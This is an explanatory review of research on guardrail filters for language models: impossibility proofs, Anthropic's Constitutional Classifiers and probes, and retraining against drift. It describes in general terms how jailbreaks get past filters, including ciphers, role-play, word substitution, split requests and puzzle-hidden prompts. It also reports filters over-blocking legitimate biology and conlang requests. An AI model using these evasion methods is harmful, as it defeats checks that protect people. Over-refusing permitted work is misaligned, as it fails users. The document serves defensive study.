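*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025; published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in 2026) offers a mathematical proof. According to NIST, Vassilev's employer, the proof shows that no finite set of guardrails is robust against all adversarial prompts. It adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which established that no consistent finite set of rules of a certain kind can prove every truth of arithmetic.

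Vassilev first assumes an ideal system with unlimited computing power that accepts prompts of any length. Its policy forbids infinitely many prompts, since adding harmless words to a forbidden prompt makes a longer forbidden one. A "checker" accepts a statement only if the statement is true and has a proof that the checker can verify. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Choose a large number *n* and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". There are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
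2. Write a program that works through all the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs. As soon as the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some *x*, the program outputs that *x* and stops.
3. This program consists of a fixed amount of code plus the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits to write. For *n* = 1,000,000 that is only 20 bits. If *n* is large enough, the whole program is therefore shorter than *n* bits.
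4. If the program ever stopped, it would be a short program that outputs an *x* which only long programs can output. That is a contradiction, so the checker never accepts a proof of the statement for any *x*, even though the statement is often true.

The truths that the checker can't verify are about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, and a filter doesn't need to know that length to block the prompt. Vassilev takes *x* from the set of prompts that the policy already blocks. He concludes that some prompts will evade any policy, but this is his interpretation of the theorem, and he doesn't prove it separately. It is also not true of every possible filter, because nothing evades a filter that blocks all inputs.

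A second theorem covers real models, which have a maximum prompt length. It uses the same statement about program length, so it leaves the same gap.

Vassilev's informal argument about ambiguity is more convincing. He points out that a historian, a researcher or a thief could ask to be shown how people break the encryption that banks use. A filter that sees only the text can't tell them apart, so it will sometimes make mistakes if the answer would help the thief. But this doesn't show that every filter will miss an attack that harmless users would never send.

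### Filters that are weaker than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a result that applies more directly to filters. The filter is required to accept nearly all prompts from a harmless source, which rules out blocking everything, and to run much faster than the model it protects. The filter's developer can try prompts on the model during training, but the filter doesn't have full access to the model's internals.

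The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic device from the 1990s. Anyone can quickly lock a message in one, but opening it takes a long calculation whose steps must be done in order, so extra computers don't speed it up. Cryptographers believe such puzzles exist but haven't proved it.

In the construction, an attacker hides a forbidden request in a puzzle, then has a language model write a prompt with the puzzle in place of the model's random choices. The prompt reads like a harmless one. The protected model recovers the puzzle, solves it and obeys the request. If solving it takes ten seconds of computation and the filter has one second, the filter can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one, however many attacks its developer has collected.

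Making these prompts takes about as much computation as writing the harmless ones. But the theorem proves only that some model has this weakness, and Ball and colleagues built theirs to have it. They admit that its behaviour may be contrived, but they note that weaknesses which once looked artificial have led to real losses, such as the theft of more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum in 2016. That is a reason for caution, but the theorem doesn't establish that such prompts exist for today's models or that an attacker could find them with little computation.

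Two other versions of the theorem cover slower filters, as long as their running time doesn't grow too steeply with the size of the problem. In one, the attacker and the model share a secret key, and in the other, the attacker uses the model's public key. Both versions therefore assume that the model cooperates with attackers, which is a strong assumption when its developer is trying to make it safe.

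In practice, a filter is at risk whenever the model can interpret an input that the filter can't. For example, a larger model may be able to read a request written in a cipher that a small filter can't distinguish from random letters. Decoding the text before filtering helps if the developer knows the cipher. The theorem doesn't rule out filters that are as capable as the model or have full access to its internals, so a probe that reads the model's activations could in principle detect a request after the model has decoded it. Ball and colleagues object that a filter as capable as the model would itself need to be made safe.

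### Reused techniques and the cost of finding new ones

A developer can accept that some attacks will always get through and still have good reasons to build a filter from known ones, because most attackers may not invent new attacks. If nearly all attackers copy existing attacks, blocking those attacks will stop most attackers. Earlier research cited by He et al. found that later jailbreaks often reuse and recombine the strategies of older ones. Most of the attacks in Piet et al.'s corpus also came from 76 exploits.

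Attackers can also combine known techniques in ways a filter has not seen. The 33 techniques that Damianakis and Psounis identified can form 6,017 different sets of one, two or three, but their templates contained only 631 combinations of any size. A filter could handle the missing combinations if it recognises each technique regardless of which others appear with it, but might fail if it has learned typical combinations instead.

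Attackers may also reuse known techniques less in the future than they have in the past. People have little reason to invent a new technique while an old one still works. Once a filter blocks the old techniques, the remaining attackers will be those willing to look for new ones, so the share of new techniques among successful attacks should rise.

But looking for something else takes effort, and a filter is useful if it adds enough of it. Suppose a filter reduces the success of each attempt from 50% to 1%. If attempts are independent, the average number needed rises from 2 to 100. Now suppose each failed attempt also carries a 5% risk that the company closes the attacker's account. The chance of succeeding before that happens is

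s / (s + (1 − s)b)

where *s* is the chance of success per attempt and *b* is the risk of losing the account after a failure. It falls from 95% to 17%. An attacker who can open new accounts for free loses much less, so the benefit depends on what else the company does.

There is some evidence that better defences make attacks take more effort. With Qwen3-4B as the model, successful adaptive attacks needed a median of 19 rounds of revision against RETA and 11 against MetaSecAlign. The comparison is rough because only seven attacks on RETA succeeded and what counts as a round varies by attack method. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) measured effort in hours, estimated from the times of red-teamers' queries and from a survey. Hours are easier to compare with the time a real attacker might put in.

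In NIST's announcement, Vassilev also says the aim should be to make new exploits cost more to find than attackers can afford, and he points out that his proof doesn't show them how to find one. He compares such exploits to unknown flaws in ordinary software, which have often taken a state's resources to find and use. But he adds that attacks on language models can use all the ambiguity of human language, so they may be easier to find.

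Sharing weakens the argument that the effort of finding new attacks deters attackers. If one person spends 100 hours finding a technique and others use it for 1,000 forbidden requests, the search took only six minutes per request. Vassilev notes that once hackers find a flaw in one company's system, somebody usually soon exploits it in other systems with the same weakness. The effort per attack should therefore be measured as the time spent on the first discovery divided by the number of uses before developers block it.

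Whether that cost is high enough depends on what the attacker wants. A filter that made each new technique cost $10,000 to find would protect the lemon cake recipe from nearly everyone, but it would not deter a well-funded group that wanted help with a biological weapon and needed to succeed only once.

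## Defining the region by forbidden content instead of known attacks

A customer can ask for the lemon cake recipe in many ways, but nearly every useful answer will contain a list of ingredients and quantities. A developer can therefore write down what the model must not reveal, generate examples of that content, and train the filter on them. These examples come from a list of forbidden subjects instead of from the attacks that somebody happened to find.

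Anthropic published the main example of this approach, Constitutional Classifiers, in January 2025. Sharma and colleagues, who built it, had first tried training models on successful red-team attacks, but found that this training didn't carry over reliably between settings, such as from ordinary text to code.

### From written rules to a filter

The process starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the system forbids and allows. One version, on chemical weapons, forbids help with acquiring or producing the most strictly controlled chemicals, turning them into weapons, or getting around the controls on them. Its list of allowed subjects is much longer and includes school chemistry, common medicines, the chemistry of baking and how to make a sandwich. It also includes harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as requests for fake IDs or ransomware. The classifiers learn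 to let these requests through, leaving them to the model's own safety training.

The researchers turned the rules into training data in four steps:

1. A language model that had no training to refuse wrote requests covering every category in the rules.
2. The same model wrote harmful and harmless answers to each request, and another model removed any accidental refusals.
3. Language models and other tools rewrote the texts in many styles. They translated and paraphrased them, changed the instructions around them, and applied known jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once.
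4. The researchers added a fixed pool of ordinary harmless requests and answers.

If the bakery's rules forbade revealing recipe quantities, the first step might produce a question about how much sugar goes into the lemon cake. The third step might rewrite that question as a play in Spanish. The bakery would also need rules for what the chatbot may discuss, such as allergens and how long the cake keeps.

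The rules about allowed content also help the filter catch attacks. When Sharma and colleagues left out the examples generated from these rules but kept the pool of ordinary requests, the classifiers caught far fewer attacks at the same limit on false positives. This is probably because harmless requests then got higher scores, so the researchers had to raise the threshold.

They trained two classifiers on the data. The input classifier reads the request. The output classifier reads only the answer and updates its score after every token (a word or part of a word), so it can stop the model partway through. Its training has to allow for the fact that nobody can undo a stop. If the scores after three tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3, and the threshold is 0.6, the answer has already stopped at the second token, and the lower score at the third makes no difference. The classifier therefore trains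 on a mixture of its current score and its highest score so far:

p = (1 − ω) × current score + ω × highest score so far

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. With ω at 0.5, *p* after the third token would be 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5. Using only the highest score from the start of training would match the real system better, but it can make training unstable because the classifier learns from only one token in each text.

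### Red-teaming the prototype

The first system covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it through the bounty platform HackerOne, and 183 actively took part. They had ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that got answers to all ten. An answer counted if its score for detail was at least half that of an unprotected model's answer. The researchers described the system's design to the participants and, for most of the programme, told them which answers had passed and let them try once more.

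The paper's title refers to "thousands of hours" of red-teaming. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, and quoted "over 3,000" as a cautious figure.

None of the 113 reports that participants submitted had answers to all ten questions, though nine had answers to more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report had more than five answers, and no participant had more than six across all their reports. The participants with the best reports mostly exploited the grading. Some asked a milder version of the question, and others got very long answers that matched many items on the grader's checklist. The defence may therefore have worked better than these counts suggest.

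Sharma and colleagues also measured what each classifier contributed, using a random tenth of the participants' prompts. Even on a model without safety training, only about 16% of these worked, because participants had changed the questions so much while trying to get past the filters. Safety training reduced this to 14%, adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%.

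The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot site, so it would have been unusable as a product. Its resistance to attack is therefore weak evidence that a filter with a normal threshold would resist attack too.

Willison objected to the aim of the test, arguing that a technique that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues counted only universal jailbreaks because they were most worried about a non-expert who needs correct answers at every stage of a long process. They illustrate this with a simple model. Each step succeeds 95% of the time with a full answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. Based on their most successful participant, they assume that an attacker gets a full answer 60% of the time and a half-detailed one otherwise. The chance of completing a step is then

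0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

For a process with *N* steps, the filter divides the attacker's chance of success by (0.95 / 0.77)ᴺ. With 50 steps that is about 36,000, which the paper rounds up to five orders of magnitude. But with five steps it is only about 3, so Willison's objection is strong for any harm that takes just a few answers. The calculation also assumes that steps are independent and that an attacker never goes back to repair a failed one, though Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers probably could.

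### A usable version and its public test

The second system covered only chemical weapons and used smaller classifiers. The researchers tested it with machine-generated attacks on ten questions. The classifiers reduced the share of attacks that succeeded against the model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. Refusals were more common on advanced chemistry, where the system blocked 26% of the questions in a graduate-level test. Running the classifiers increased the computation required by 23.7%.

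In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to make a system of this kind answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it in total. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one. The winning methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing suspicious words with innocent ones, all well-known kinds of technique.

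This result is less favourable than the prototype's, but the two tests differed in more than the threshold. Participants in the public test learned from an automated grader whether each answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could update them after spotting an attack.

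### Judging the request and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, from January 2026, describes how Anthropic changed the design. Cunningham and colleagues had found that attackers could split a request into harmless-looking pieces, or get the model to answer in a code that made sense only alongside the request. The bakery has the same problem if a customer tells the chatbot to write "sand" for sugar and "rain" for lemon juice. An output classifier that reads only the answer finds advice about mixing sand and rain, but one that reads both sides of the conversation also has the customer's definitions of those words.

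These disguises also make the model less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of them to difficult science questions, accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. An attacker who gets past the filter this way may therefore get a wrong answer, but the difference between the two suggests that other disguises might reduce accuracy less.

The new design, an "exchange classifier" that reads both sides of the conversation, roughly halved the rate of high-risk weaknesses, meaning attacks that got acceptable answers to more than five of the eight questions. But it was more expensive to run. Against the older pair of classifiers, red-teamers found four techniques that got at least half-detailed answers to every question, after an average of 27 hours' work by the finders' own estimates. They found one such technique against the exchange classifier, and it took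 100 hours.

### A cheap first stage

To reduce computation, the researchers put a smaller classifier in front. It reads everything and passes suspicious conversations to the larger one, which decides whether to block them. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because they use some extra computation but don't block anyone by themselves.

The smaller classifier used about a third as much compute as the larger one and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. If the larger one uses 1 unit of compute per conversation, the two stages together use 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units on average. The first stage accounts for more than three-quarters of that, so the next saving had to come from reducing that stage's compute.

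### Linear probes

The final system uses a linear probe as its first stage. While a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which it normally discards after use. A linear probe applies logistic regression to the protected model's activations instead of to an embedding from another model:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* the weights, *b* a constant, and σ the function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The model has already computed *a*, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a medium-sized open-weight model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

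Training a probe to score unfinished answers is difficult when the labels apply to whole answers. Suppose two answers start with the same harmless paragraph about baking, and only one goes on to reveal the forbidden recipe. The shared paragraph is labelled harmful in one case and harmless in the other. Ordinary training would push its score towards 0.5, and the system might then stop harmless answers early.

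The researchers solved this by giving each token a weight in training that grows exponentially with *z* = w · a + b, the probe's total before σ converts it into a score. If *z* is −3 for a token in the opening paragraph and 2 for a token in the recipe, the opening token gets e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e²), or less than 1%, of their combined weight. The probe can then score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. A high score anywhere in a harmless answer still gets a large weight, so training strongly discourages false alarms. The researchers also averaged *z* over 16 tokens so that one odd word couldn't stop an answer.

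They compared the probe with separate classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teaming, with every threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe, nearly as few as against a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone or combining two separate classifiers. But the probe wrongly flagged more harmless scientific requests.

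The final system runs the probe on everything. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system also runs the Haiku classifier and combines the two scores before conversion, weighting the probe's at 55% and the classifier's at 45%. In a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of conversations to the classifier.

### How much better is the final system?

The paper compares four designs. The first is Anthropic's own rebuilt version of the older pair of classifiers, and its running cost is set at 100:

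| System | High-risk weaknesses found | Red-team queries | Refusals, real traffic | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The cost saving is large and convincing. Anthropic puts the cost of running the final system at roughly 1% of that of running Claude Opus 4. The refusal rate fell from 0.38% in the original system to 0.05%, which Anthropic describes as an 87% drop. Most of that drop came before any of the new techniques, since the rebuilt version of the older design already had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. The final system's rate is about a third lower than the rebuilt version's.

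The evidence that the final system is harder to attack is limited because red-teamers found only one weakness in it. If it had the same rate of weaknesses as the two-stage system, they would have found 1.7 on average in 198,000 queries, and one or none about 48% of the time. Even at the rate of the older pair of classifiers, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. These estimates make the simplifying assumption that weaknesses are independent, and the researchers also changed the rewards and half of the questions between tests. The final system uses far less compute and is probably at least as hard to attack.

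No participant found a universal jailbreak for it in an estimated 1,736 hours. But the bounty hunters didn't find one for the two-stage system either, and outside experts later did.

All of these results are Anthropic's reports on its own product, and its staff wrote both papers, chose the questions and designed the grading. The attackers were mostly outsiders with money at stake, so the results are more credible than those of a purely internal test. Cunningham and colleagues thank the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and the research group FAR.AI for attacking various versions, but don't say what each found.

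### Does this escape overfitting?

Written rules define which subjects are forbidden, but the disguises in the training data still come from known techniques. The input classifier could therefore learn to recognize the translations, ciphers and role-plays it was trained on and miss a disguise that nobody thought to include.

Sharma and colleagues tested this with 5,681 attacks that used only techniques missing from the rewriting step, some of them entirely new. They describe the blocking rate of over 95% as a result on held-out attacks, but Anthropic's own summary gives the number of test prompts as 10,000, so the figure may include some familiar techniques. They also used their jailbreak dataset to choose the thresholds, but there were only two, so this probably didn't inflate the result much. Although every attack used one of the same ten questions, the result is still better evidence on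 held-out techniques than most filters have.

The output classifier did better on the held-out attacks than on the familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues give the sensible explanation that a new disguise changes the request but not necessarily the answer. If a customer gets the lemon cake recipe by asking the chatbot to correct a recipe card, the answer still contains the right quantities, so the attack isn't new to the output classifier. They add that some unfamiliar disguises damaged the model's answers in ways that made them look more suspicious.

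That is the best reason to expect a content-based filter to generalise, but it applies mainly to filters that check the model's answer. Llama Guard's training also centres on forbidden content, yet it missed most requests once they were encoded, and a list of forbidden subjects doesn't help a filter that can't recognise them. Larger classifiers may recognise more, and Sharma and colleagues found that the input classifier's generalisation gap shrank with larger models.

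A probe might also help with requests that only the protected model can decode, but the tests don't show whether it does. The 7,000 exchanges came from red-teamers whose attacks weren't used in training, but these red-teamers may have used the same techniques as others.

Anthropic's rules don't rely on content alone, either. Anthropic instructs its input classifier to flag any conversation in which the user tries to teach the model a cipher or a new language, whatever the message is about. This blocks ciphers that nobody has invented yet, but also novelists who want help with an imaginary language.

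A filter can also overfit to generated data. The dangerous requests a language model generates may differ from those attackers type, and a filter trained on generated requests can do well on generated tests because they resemble its training data. Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying only on synthetic benchmarks can lead to overfitting, and recommend regular red-teaming by people.

### New techniques and new harms

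Suppose the bakery builds one filter from its collection of grandmother plays and another from written rules that protect its recipes and supplier prices. It then receives two new attacks. One asks for the recipe through a correction, a technique that wasn't used to build either filter. The other uses a grandmother play to ask about the bakery's plans for a second shop, which nobody thought to put in the rules.

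| | Filter built from known attacks | Filter built from rules |
|---|---|---|
| New technique, old payload (recipe by correction) | Catches it only if it learned to recognise the payload, or if corrections resemble plays | More likely to catch it, especially if it also reads the answer |
| Known technique, new harm (shop plans by play) | May catch it by recognising the play | Probably misses it |

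The rule-based filter handles the first attack better. The filter built from attacks may handle the second better, but only if it treats any play as suspicious. Adding harmless plays to its training data to stop it from over-blocking would remove much of that advantage.

A filter defined by forbidden content can miss a new kind of harm, sometimes by design. The chemical-weapons classifiers were trained to allow requests for ransomware, so a known jailbreak used to request it should get past them unless something else stops it. Sangfor's filter had a similar gap by accident, because its original training had not covered gambling.

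The rule-based approach is the better starting point for a developer worried about a few catastrophic harms. There are far fewer ways to cause a chemical disaster than ways to phrase a question, and experts can list the dangerous steps before any attacker asks about them. The approach suits a general chatbot less well, because nobody can list everything the chatbot shouldn't say.

Even within a listed subject, someone has to decide which requests to block. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with broad restrictions on biology, then spent several weeks rewriting its classifier's rules with the help of experts. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards*, the retrained classifier reduced the number of biology requests diverted to another model by about 85% in testing. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the other model,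 so some professional biologists can't use Fable 5 for their work.

Computer security is harder still, because the same scan for weaknesses can help a company repair its software or help an attacker break in. Anthropic trains its classifiers to sort such requests into four categories, from clearly dangerous to clearly harmless, but even detailed rules can't distinguish between users who send identical requests. In its plan for Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic therefore exempts some users from the classifiers' restrictions on answers.

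## Updating the blocked region as new attacks appear

A filter built from known attacks goes out of date when people invent new techniques, and one built from rules does when somebody thinks of a harm the rules don't mention. Harmless traffic changes too, so a filter can start blocking harmless requests of a kind that nobody was making when its developer trained it. Researchers call these changes drift.

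### Exposure time

An attack's exposure time is the period during which attackers can use it successfully. It starts with the first use and ends when the developer deploys a fix:

exposure time = time to discovery + time to repair

Fast repair matters most for attacks that spread. Suppose a customer gets the lemon cake recipe by asking the chatbot to correct a recipe card. The bakery's staff notice ten days later and take one more day to retrain the filter, so the exposure time is 11 days. Halving the repair time would shorten the exposure time by less than 5%. But if customers tell each other about the trick and its use doubles every two days, about 30% of successful uses happen on the last day, while the staff are retraining the filter.

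Further delay can occur between an outsider's report and the start of the repair. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave draws on the experience of FAR.AI, the non-profit he leads, which tests models for many leading developers before release. He says developers listen to its reports, but they dispute how severe the problems are, set their own timetables for updating safeguards and don't promise to act. FAR.AI has better contacts than most outsiders, so others probably wait longer.

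### How quickly a fixed filter ages

Piet and colleagues collected attacks dating from February to December 2023, which let them measure how a filter's performance changed over those ten months. The attacks are real, but the researchers had to simulate how often people used most of them. For each day, they drew ten attacks from the voting website's archive. Half the time, on average, they imitated a novice, who picks an attack with probability proportional to its votes. Otherwise they imitated an experienced user, who picks one with probability proportional to how fast its votes are rising.

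They also treated the day an attack's votes peaked as the first day of its use. This leaves out the period when only a few people know about the attack, which may be much of its exposure time.

When a filter was trained on the first month of data and then left unchanged, its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. The average for the whole period was about 4%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

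The 5.5% rate is an average over old and new attacks. If, as seems likely, the misses were concentrated in a few newer techniques, an attacker who used one of them would have got through much more often.

### Retraining on the filter's own labels

Having people label all of each week's traffic to retrain the filter is too expensive, so Piet and colleagues used the filter's own labels. Each week they added the new inputs, with these labels, to the training data and trained a new filter on everything collected so far. The false negative rate for the whole period fell from about 4% to 0.3%, again at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Retraining with the correct labels did no better.

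A filter can keep up with gradually changing attacks by retraining on inputs it has labeled itself. Suppose the bakery's filter scores this week's attacks at 0.90, its threshold is 0.50, and the attacks change enough each week to lower their score by 0.15. A fixed filter scores them at 0.75, 0.60 and 0.45 over the next three weeks, so it starts missing them in the third. With weekly retraining, the filter scores the first week's changed attacks at 0.75 and correctly labels them as attacks. If retraining on them raises their score back to 0.90, the next week's attacks score 0.75 instead of 0.60.

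If the bakery retrains only once a month, the filter will have labelled the third week's attacks as harmless, and retraining on those labels will teach it to let them through. A completely new technique that scores 0.10 on its first day causes the same problem even with weekly retraining. Self-labelling therefore works only if attacks change gradually and the filter starts out accurate.

Piet and colleagues found this weakness when they started with one week of human labels instead of a month. These are the shares of attacks that the filter missed at a false positive rate of 0.3%:

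| Retraining | Filter's own labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Weekly | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Monthly | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| Every two months | 4.5% | 0.4% |

Monthly retraining on the filter's own labels barely helped here, although it had worked well after a full month of human labels. Retraining on only the half of the new data that the filter was least sure about, to save computation, also worked badly. Even after starting with a full month of labels, the filter retrained this way missed 2.2% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, slightly more than the 2.0% it missed without any retraining.

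The 0.3% average also doesn't show how often the filter caught an exploit the first time it appeared. Most of the test attacks reused the same 76 exploits, so after the filter had correctly labelled an exploit once, it received close copies for weeks. This is still a reasonable test of ordinary traffic, because real attackers copy each other too.

Piet and colleagues make two assumptions that further limit the result. The first is that attackers don't know about the filter or don't adapt to it. An attacker who knew about the filter could send many inputs that score just below the threshold, and the filter would add them to its training data as harmless. The second is that the correct label for a text never changes. If the bakery decides in June that its plans for a second shop are secret, a filter trained in May will keep labelling questions about them as harmless, and retraining on those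 labels can't correct the error.

### Testing a suspected technique with known payloads

To find attacks that self-labelling would miss, Piet and colleagues built a second system, called active monitoring. It looks at what an input makes a model do, so the input need not resemble any known attack. The system has four steps:

1. Check whether the model's answer to the input was harmful, and ignore the input if it wasn't.
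2. Have a language model separate the payload from the text around it.
3. Put ten known forbidden requests into that text, one at a time, and give each result to a model. Each request asks for a different kind of harm.
4. Flag the input as a jailbreak if the ten answers contain at least five different kinds of harm.

Counting kinds of harm distinguishes reusable techniques from one-off attacks. If the bakery tests the grandmother play this way, the chatbot might reveal supplier prices in one answer and staff wages in another. But if the original input was a long story about lemon cake, the chatbot may ignore each new payload and give the recipe ten times. The system doesn't flag the story because the answers reveal only one kind of secret.

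Active monitoring caught 95.9% of the attacks that had drawn a harmful answer, at a false positive rate of 1%. Among all attempted attacks, including failed ones, it caught 81.5%. The retrained filter did better on both counts, but it did worse on the two automated attack methods missing from its training data. Active monitoring caught 79% and 51% of the successful attacks made with those methods, while the filter caught 14% and 10%. Most of the attacks that active monitoring missed contained nonsensical text, which made the payload hard to separate.

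Because of its false positives, the system is better suited to finding attacks for people to examine than to labelling training data. Some of these came from the program that checked for harmful answers, which reacted to words such as "wound" and "abuse". Active monitoring also can't stop an attack from succeeding the first time, because it starts only after a model has given a harmful answer.

### Finding new threats at Sangfor

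Ming and colleagues describe a system that Sangfor has used since April 2026 to update its commercial filter. They argue for fast updates partly by citing Piet and colleagues for the claim that new attack variants emerge daily. But Piet and colleagues also found that attacks as a whole changed slowly. Both can be true if most new attacks closely resemble old ones, in which case fast updates matter mainly for the few that don't.

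Sangfor's system searches live traffic for unfamiliar subjects using a novelty score. It computes an embedding of each conversation, finds the ten most similar texts in the filter's training data, and averages their cosine distances:

s(x) = (1/10) × Σ [1 − cos(x, xᵢ)]

Here x₁ to x₁₀ are the embeddings of those ten texts. If the bakery used this score, a question about lemon cake might have an average similarity of 0.90 to its ten nearest neighbours, giving a score of 0.10. A question about the second shop might have an average similarity of 0.55, giving a score of 0.45.

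The system scores each training text against all the others and sets the threshold at the score that only 1% of them exceed. So if live traffic were just like the training data, about 10,000 of every million conversations would still count as novel. The system therefore groups the flagged conversations and shows staff only clusters with at least 30 members. The staff decide whether each cluster is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what people ask about, or noise. For example, if the bakery starts selling pumpkin bread, questions about it may well form a cluster.

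The novelty score isn't used to find new techniques, because Ming and colleagues consider techniques too varied to detect reliably by automatic means. Sangfor's staff collect them by hand from customer feedback, internal red-teaming, research papers and security forums. Staff discover even new subjects mainly through customer complaints, as when a bank notices that the filter has let through requests for help with gambling. People therefore still find most new threats, and Ming and colleagues don't report how many the novelty score found first.

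### From 30 examples to a new filter

Once staff confirm a threat, they write a description of it, including what doesn't count as an instance of it, and attach at least 30 examples. For a new technique, a language model infers rewriting rules from the examples and applies them to plain requests from a pool of more than 50,000 harmful and 50,000 harmless ones. Most of the harmless requests in the resulting batch are ordinary, but 20–30% must be deliberately difficult.

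The model writes both harmful requests and difficult harmless ones about each new subject. For gambling, the harmful requests include one about which betting system is more scientific, and the harmless ones include one about how banks can detect illegal flows of money. Further checks remove mislabeled texts, using the boundary that staff wrote into the description. Staff have to draw that boundary carefully because any mistake in it will affect thousands of training texts.

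To choose which texts to keep, the system then runs the current filter eight times on each text. It calls a text hard if the filter is ever wrong or its average confidence is 0.8 or less. It keeps every hard text and adds some easy ones. It adds a quarter as many easy texts as hard ones for the label the filter handles worse, and half as many for the other label.

Based on the published totals for role-play, about 1,104 harmless texts were hard, compared with 570 harmful ones, because the existing filter blocked most harmless role-play. The system added 276 easy harmless texts and 285 easy harmful ones, bringing the total to 2,235 out of about 4,000 texts.

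Ming and colleagues compared this mixture with three others. These are the filter's F1 scores on each threat:

| Training texts kept | Gambling | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 97.32 | 98.46 |
| Hard texts only | 90.06 | 89.37 |
| Hard texts, with the two rates for easy texts swapped | 94.00 | 97.26 |
| Hard texts, with the rates described above | 98.61 | 98.44 |

Training only on hard texts clearly made the filter worse. But the chosen mixture did no better than the full batch on role-play and only slightly better on gambling, so its main benefit is needing 31% to 44% fewer new training texts. This benefit recurs with each update, because the system trains every new version from the original base model on the texts kept from all rounds. Starting from the base model also lets Sangfor discard a bad update completely.

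After training, the system checks the filter's F1 score on the new threat. If the score is below 90, the system generates new data. If the score is at least 95, and no score on an earlier threat has fallen by more than 5 points, the new version is ready to deploy. Otherwise, the system gives the filter a round of reinforcement learning on all the data so far, penalizing it more for missing a harmful text than for blocking a harmless one. After two failed attempts, staff take over.

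### Speed, forgetting and overfitting

A typical update took about 16 hours. Staff spent two hours on the description and examples, and the system then spent five hours generating data, three checking it and six training. Two of the six rounds described in the paper also needed reinforcement learning, which added eight hours. Sangfor's manual process took 40 to 90 hours. Ming and colleagues say the new process takes roughly a fifth of the time, though a 24-hour update would take three-fifths as long as a 40-hour manual one.

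These figures measure repair time from when staff begin confirming the threat, so they exclude any earlier exposure. An attack that goes unnoticed for a month leaves the system exposed for about a month, whether the repair takes 16 hours or 90.

In about two months, the filter passed the system's test for 14 of 15 new threats without staff having to take over. The exception was an attack in a language that the data-generating models wrote badly. The filter could pass without blocking every attack of the kind tested. The system handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it doesn't cover attacks that develop over several messages.

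Retraining a filter on new threats can make it forget old ones, but this hardly happened in the six rounds:

| Threat | F1 after its own round | F1 after the sixth round |
|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 96.65 | 96.24 |
| False claims about territory | 98.98 | 99.12 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 99.21 | 99.22 |
| Gambling | 98.61 | 98.20 |
| Role-play | 98.44 | 97.87 |

Scores on six public benchmarks also stayed level or rose by up to 3 points. On XSTest, which measures excessive blocking, the final version scored 82.68, better than before the updates but still below the 84.63 scored by the smallest version of Qwen3Guard.

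One result suggests the updates can cause overfitting. In the role-play round, reinforcement learning improved the score on all five threats in the training data by between 1 and 5 points. But the score on mathematical symbols, a technique not yet in the training data, fell from 73.19 to 68.67. Ming and colleagues don't discuss this fall. The fall may not be typical, because in an earlier round the same kind of training raised the score on dangerous safety advice, also unseen at the time, from 69.35 to 71.29. The system's deployment rule wouldn't detect a fall like this, since it covers only the new threat and earlier ones. A developer could check for this by keeping one known technique out of training in every round.

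Sangfor has a commercial interest in these results. Two of the paper's authors work there, and the lead author did the research as an intern there. The test data came mostly from Sangfor's own traffic, and the reported scores appear to be the ones the system used to decide whether to deploy each version, so it isn't surprising that every version passed. Ming and colleagues have released nine test sets, so outsiders can try other filters on the same threats, but they can't check the repair times or the 14 successes.

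The list of threats also reflects the rules of the country where Sangfor operates. It includes false claims about which country a territory belongs to, and one of the filter's ten general categories is subversion of state power. If staff confirm a kind of political speech as a threat, a system like this can extend the blocked region to cover it as quickly as it can for dangerous chemistry.

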